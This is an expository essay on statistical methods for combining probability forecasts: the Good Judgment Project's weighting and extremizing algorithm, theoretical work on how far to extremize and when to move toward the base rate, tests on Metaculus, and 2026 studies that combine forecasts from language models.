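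In the model, an event happens if Z*, the sum of all the relevant evidence, is greater than zero. Forecaster k reacts to Zₖ, an imperfect version of that sum. Bias is the mean of Zₖ minus the mean of Z*, information is the covariance of Zₖ and Z*, and noise is the variance of Zₖ minus that covariance. An aggregation method can also have these three properties, so the model can be used to compare the method with a typical individual whose forecasts went into it.

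Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues analyzed forecasts on the Good Judgment Project's yes-or-no questions that were open for up to 180 days. They used a Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, while the tournament's ran from 0 to 2. Averaging the forecasts that untrained people working alone made 30 days before the outcome reduced noise, which lowered the score by about 0.07. It also increased bias and lost information, which raised the score by about 0.02. The simple average therefore scored about 0.05 better than a typical individual.

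Averaging on an unbounded scale avoided most of that loss. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues used probits, which stretch out the ends of the probability range much as log-odds do. Averaging the probits reduced noise and left bias and information almost unchanged. The researchers then added three steps modeled on the project's algorithm: using only the most recent forecasts, weighting forecasters by accuracy and how often they updated, and recalibrating. For each question, they fitted the parameters using all the other questions.

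When all three steps were used, selecting recent forecasts and weighting forecasters contributed about equally to reducing noise. Recalibration produced nearly all the reduction in bias and most of the gain in information. The model measures information by how strongly the forecasts vary with the outcomes, so extremizing can raise it without new facts about the event, by making up for evidence that the forecasters did not share.

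Recalibrating the average of the probits, with no selection or weighting, did about as well as any combination of steps. This agrees with the first season's finding that the transformation helped most. However, recalibration here could also shift all the forecasts up or down, as in the study of 176 questions, so extremizing alone does not account for its contribution.

The analysis also found that recalibration sometimes added noise to forecasts made long before the outcome, apparently because it had fit chance patterns in the other questions. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues suggested addressing this with elastic net regularization, which the project also used to fit its final algorithm. For superforecasters, simple averaging did about as well as the fitted methods except shortly before the outcome. This result is consistent with the algorithm's small gain in the fourth season.

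Prediction markets reduced all three kinds of error and gained more information than any other method that needs no past results. Traders can see a price, look for evidence that it is wrong, and act on what they find. The comparison used only the second season's double auctions, so it rests on much less data than the poll results.

### What the headline margins measure

The best-known figures for the project's success are much larger than any of these gains. AI Impacts' accompanying blog post quotes a statement that the project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Although the control group's forecast was a simple average, these figures don't isolate the algorithm's contribution.

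But the comparison was between different forecasters working under different conditions. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes the project's lead over the simple average of the crowd to training, incentives for careful thinking in teams and markets, elite teams of superforecasters, and the algorithms. To isolate the algorithm's effect, one has to apply both it and the simple average to the same people's forecasts, as the fourth-season comparison does.

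*Research Summary: Prediction Polling* gives early-season estimates that training and teamwork each reduced error by 10% and the algorithm reduced it by 35%. If these effects are independent, they multiply, and all three together would reduce error by about 47% (1 − 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.65). The total margin can therefore be large even if the algorithm contributed much less.

Another well-known claim is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) traced this claim to a comparison by Goldstein and colleagues between the project and a prediction market inside the intelligence community. The project's best method scored 0.15 and the analysts' market scored 0.23, a difference of about 35%.

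That method took recent forecasts from a selection of the project's poll participants, not just superforecasters, weighted them, and extremized the result. Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project, later confirmed that the comparison had no pool made up only of superforecasters. Goldstein and colleagues picked the method after seeing the results, but they reported that several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it.

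The same study suggests that how forecasts were combined mattered a great deal. The project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and a simple average of its forecasters' predictions did notably worse. The project applied its algorithm only to the volunteers' forecasts. The analysts traded in a market, so the comparison cannot show how well they would have done in a poll with the same weighting and extremizing. In the discussion below the essay, Misha Yagudin argues that such a poll would probably have narrowed the gap.

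## Work since 2015 on how far to extremize and when not to

The project chose *a* by fitting it to past questions, which gave useful values but did not explain why some groups needed more extremizing than others. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, derived the right amount from how much each forecaster knows and how much of that knowledge the others share. Later researchers questioned whether forecasts should move away from 0.5 at all, and looked for a safe amount of extremizing when nobody knows how much evidence the forecasters share.

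### A pool of partly shared evidence

The model treats everything that bears on an event as a pool of tiny pieces of evidence, some for the event and some against. The event happens if the pieces add up to more than zero. Each forecaster sees only the sum of some of the pieces. The sum of the whole pool has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so someone who had seen none of the evidence would forecast 50%.

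Suppose a forecaster sees a fraction δ of the pool, and that part adds up to x. The unseen part has mean 0 and variance 1 − δ, so the probability that the whole pool is positive is

p = Φ(x / √(1 − δ))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. People who see little of the pool stay close to 0.5, while people who see almost all of it give forecasts near 0 or 1. The model assumes that everyone is calibrated and nobody makes random errors, so it includes only one of the two causes of underconfidence that Baron and colleagues described, unshared evidence.

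If all the forecasters see the same pieces, they give the same forecast, and it needs no extremizing. If no two forecasters see the same piece, their sums can simply be added together:

combined forecast = Φ(Σx / √(1 − Σδ))

The combined forecast is more extreme than the average because the evidence adds up and because less of the pool remains unseen.

Between these limits, suppose that each of N forecasters sees a fraction δ of the pool and that every pair has a proportion λ of their evidence in common. The model then averages the forecasts on the probit scale, which is the inverse of Φ, and multiplies the result by

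γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ), where γ = N / (1 + (N − 1)λ)

γ works like an effective number of independent forecasters. It equals N when the N forecasters share no information and 1 when they share all of it. The table applies the formula to two forecasters who both forecast 0.70.

| Share of the pool each forecaster sees | Information overlap | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 0.70 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.72 |
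| 20% | 50% | 0.77 |
| 20% | 0% | 0.89 |
| 80% | 95% | 0.71 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.78 |

This may explain why the superforecasters' polls needed an *a* of only 1.32 in the fourth season, compared with 1.5 for regular teams. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar argue that superforecasters know a great deal and work in groups, so each forecast already uses nearly all the evidence the team has.

If the overlap stays the same, greater knowledge makes the combined forecast more extreme. At 80% overlap, it is 0.72 if each person sees a fifth of the pool of evidence and 0.78 if each sees four-fifths, because two well-informed people with different evidence together know almost everything relevant. Shared evidence is what makes extremizing unnecessary, so Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar suggest averaging the forecasts of close collaborators and using more extreme methods for people who study separate sources.

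Even in this model, extremizing can make the forecast on a particular question worse. The ideal multiplier depends on the evidence each person happens to see, and it can be below 1. But its distribution is centered at 1 or higher, so a small push away from 0.5 helps more often than it hurts.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar tested the method on 123 questions that 44 superforecasters had answered in the second season. They estimated δ and λ separately for each question from the forecasts alone. This is possible because better-informed people give forecasts further from 0.5, and people with the same evidence give similar forecasts. Unlike the logit aggregator, the method needs no past outcomes, because the model assumes that the forecasters have no shared bias.

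On a Brier scale from 0 to 1, half the range of the tournament's scale, the simple average scored 0.132, the mean of the log-odds 0.128, and the new method 0.123. The new method's improvement over the simple average is about 7%, close to what the full algorithm achieved for superforecasters in the fourth season. However, the model assumes that an uninformed person would say 50%. Only 23 of the 123 events happened, so someone who knew how such questions usually turn out would have said about 19%.

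### Moving away from the base rate

Lichtendahl and colleagues object that most extremizing methods, including the project's, rely on this assumption. They define extremizing as moving the average further from the base rate, the probability that everyone would give before seeing any specific evidence. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%.

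Suppose the base rate is 10% and two forecasters with independent evidence say 20% and 25%. Their evidence multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 2.25 and by 3, which gives a combined forecast of about 43%. The project's formula with *a* = 2 instead lowers the mean of 22.5% to about 8%. If 43% of such events happen, the expected Brier score on the tournament's scale is 0.57 for the simple average, 0.74 for the extremized forecast, and 0.49 for the correct forecast.

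The two definitions conflict only when the average lies between the base rate and 0.5. If the base rate is 19% and the average is 5%, extremizing lowers the forecast under both definitions. If the average is 30%, the project's formula lowers it, but extremizing as Lichtendahl and colleagues define it raises it. This helps explain how the formula could work well in a tournament where most events did not happen, since many of its corrections would have been in the right direction anyway.

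Sometimes the average forecast should be moved toward the base rate, an adjustment Lichtendahl and colleagues call anti-extremizing. One reason is that forecasters may share evidence. In an example adapted from their paper, a lender's default rate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, so the base rate for a default on the next loan is 50%. Someone who has seen d defaults among n loans should forecast a default probability of (d + 1)/(n + 2).

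Two experts have each seen two loans. One saw two defaults and forecasts 0.75, and the other saw one default and forecasts 0.50, for an average of 0.625. If they looked at four different loans, three of the four defaulted, and the right forecast is 4/6, or 0.67. But if both experts saw the same defaulted loan, there are only three loans and two defaults. The right forecast is then 3/5, or 0.60, which is closer to the base rate than the average is, because the average gives the shared default too much influence.

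Anti-extremizing can also be right when forecasts fall on both sides of the base rate. Suppose the base rate is 10% and two people with independent evidence forecast 2% and 30%. Their average, 16%, is above the base rate. But the first person's evidence cuts the odds by a factor of 5.4, while the second's raises them by a factor of only 3.9. Combining the evidence gives a forecast of about 7%.

The published version of the paper, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2022), reports that the method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set. This happened far more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate.

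These percentages may not carry over to crowds of people. In the 2019 version, Lichtendahl and colleagues combined three statistical models' predictions of mortgage defaults and defective used cars. All three models learned from the same records, so they probably shared more evidence than volunteers reading different news sources. The base rates of defaults and defects are also easy to measure, at about 8.5% and 12.3%. To estimate a base rate for a treaty or a coup, someone first has to decide which past events to count.

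### A factor for when the overlap is unknown

A list of forecasts alone usually does not show how much evidence the forecasters share. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, looked for an amount of extremizing that would work well even in the worst case. In their setup, someone chooses a way to combine forecasts, and an adversary then chooses what each forecaster knows to make that method perform as badly as possible.

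They scored each method by how much it reduces the expected squared error compared with always answering the base rate, divided by the reduction available to someone who had all the forecasters' evidence. A score of 1 means the method does as well as that person would, and 0 means it does no better than the base rate.

No method can guarantee anything if the adversary faces no restrictions. Suppose two people each see the result of a different fair coin flip and must forecast whether the flips match. Seeing one flip doesn't help predict a match, so both people answer 50%, although together they know the answer. Neyman and Roughgarden exclude such cases by assuming that evidence has diminishing returns. In their version of this condition, giving one more piece of evidence to two groups of forecasters never makes it harder for one group to predict what the other believes.

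For k forecasters, their rule is

combined forecast = base rate + d × (average − base rate)

d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) / (k² − k − 1)

The factor d is 1.29 for two forecasters, 1.53 for five and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3 (about 1.73) as the crowd grows. In the example with a base rate of 10% and forecasts of 20% and 25%, the rule gives 26%. This is well below the 43% that would be justified if the forecasters had independent evidence, because the rule also has to work when they have seen the same evidence.

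Neyman and Roughgarden illustrate the compromise with a quantity that is the sum of k signals. The best extremizing factor is k if each forecaster sees a different, independent signal, and 1 if all the signals are identical. With 100 forecasters, it could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 100.

For two forecasters, the rule guarantees 76% of the possible improvement, compared with 71% for the simple average, and no method can guarantee more. The guarantee shrinks quickly in larger groups, to 41% for five forecasters and under 3% for a hundred. For a crowd as large as the project's, the result supports moderate extremizing but guarantees very little about accuracy.

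The theorem also covers estimates of any numerical quantity, such as economic growth, and the rule can produce impossible probabilities. With a base rate of 50%, an average forecast of 90% and a factor of 1.73, it gives 119%.

### The test on Metaculus

Jaime Sevilla applied the factor to log-odds, which avoids impossible probabilities. In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021), he tested this version on 899 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. The scores below are Brier scores on a 0-to-1 scale, and every method in the table gives more weight to recent forecasts.

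| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Mean of the probabilities | 0.122 |
| Mean of the log-odds | 0.116 |
| Mean of the log-odds, best factor in hindsight (1.55) | 0.111 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, away from 50% | 0.111 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, away from 36% | 0.106 |

The theoretical factor did as well as the best factor Sevilla could find in hindsight, lowering the score of the log-odds mean by about 4%. Since the formula depends only on the number of forecasters, this is evidence that extremizing can work without being tuned to known outcomes.

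Moving forecasts away from 36% instead of 50% lowered the score by about another 4%, which supports Lichtendahl and colleagues. But this score depends on hindsight, because 36% was the share of these same questions in which the event happened. Most of the advantage should remain if that rate is stable, since anyone could then estimate it from earlier questions. Sevilla found weak evidence that the rate was stable.

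Weighting by recency mattered more than the choice of factor. The simple average scored 0.138, so giving more weight to recent forecasts reduced the mean's error by about 12%.

Neyman had reservations about this use of the theorem. He told Sevilla that it was unclear what a base rate meant when combining log-odds, and that the factor should ultimately come from data. In the discussion below the essay, he suspected that a crowd whose forecasts agree closely should be extremized less, since agreement suggests shared evidence. A reader suggested better starting points than the overall rate, such as the closing forecast on an earlier version of the same question, or forecasts from well-calibrated people with no special knowledge of the subject.

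Another objection is that people on a platform that displays the crowd's forecast can use it as evidence, so their forecasts are less independent than those of people who answer privately. If everyone has already moved toward the crowd, extremizing the average counts some of the same evidence again. The objection is even stronger for a prediction market, where traders always see the price. Even so, extremizing with an *a* of 1.32, chosen in advance, improved the forecasts from the project's own superforecaster market, perhaps because its prices moved too little.

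The right factor can also change as a crowd improves. Metaculus forecasts were clearly underconfident before 2020 but much better calibrated afterward. When one critic repeatedly refitted the factor to the latest 100 questions, the extremized forecasts did barely better than unextremized ones over the most recent 200 or so questions. A factor's success on a platform's old questions is weak evidence that it will work on new ones, unless the crowd's calibration has stayed the same.

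### Weighting and language-model ensembles in 2026

Recent work on weighting still relies heavily on the project's methods. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, used 694,442 of the project's forecasts on 303 questions. He kept the most recent 72% of forecasts and weighted each forecaster by past accuracy multiplied by how often they updated. Each factor ran from 0.1 to 1, so one forecaster could have up to 100 times the weight of another. He then extremized with *a* = 1.5, a value from earlier research.

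Martin compared this with Bayesian networks, which predict an outcome from the statistical dependencies among several variables. His main measure was the probability that an event that happened had received a higher forecast than one that did not. The weighted and extremized average scored 0.985 and the best network 0.94. The older approach remains hard to beat, but these scores don't show which part of it matters, because extremizing has no effect on a measure of ranking and Martin did not report a score for the simple average.

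Researchers have also begun to combine forecasts from language models. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tested extremizing by multiplying the log-odds of an ensemble's mean forecasts by √3, the limit of Neyman and Roughgarden's factor. The Brier score worsened by 1.7%, from 0.1517 to 0.1542, although a similar factor had improved the forecasts of Metaculus's human crowd.

Shared evidence is one possible reason. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites research showing that the forecasts of leading models can be highly correlated. Under the partial-information model, such forecasts should be extremized only a little. The test also tried only one factor and moved every forecast away from 0.5, whatever the base rate. Using a smaller factor or moving forecasts away from a point other than 0.5 might have helped.

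Extremizing also made the forecasts less consistent. The probabilities that an event will and will not happen should add up to 100%, and extremizing increased the squared error in that total by 61%. For example, if a model gives 60% to an event and 50% to its opposite, extremizing raises the total from 110% to 117%.

Extremizing assumes that the average forecast is on the right side of the base rate more often than not. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tested a crowd of language models whose average was no better than chance at telling true statements from false ones. He asked 15 models, without internet access, for probabilities on questions from the prediction market Manifold. On the 94 questions that closed after all the models' training data ended, the mean probability had a Brier score of 0.313 on the scale from 0 to 1, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Averaging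 log-odds, which usually gives a more extreme forecast, did worse than averaging probabilities. For the ten larger models, it scored 0.360, compared with 0.312 for the mean probability.

Douven did better with weights fitted to 160 older questions, which lowered the score to 0.241. The weights tended to be larger for models whose errors differed from the others', and were almost unrelated to the models' own accuracy. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher probability from one of those models lowered the combined forecast. The project's weights depended mainly on each person's record and could not use a forecaster's mistakes in this way. But even the fitted weights did only slightly better than always answering 50%, and 94 questions are too few to show how well they would work elsewhere.
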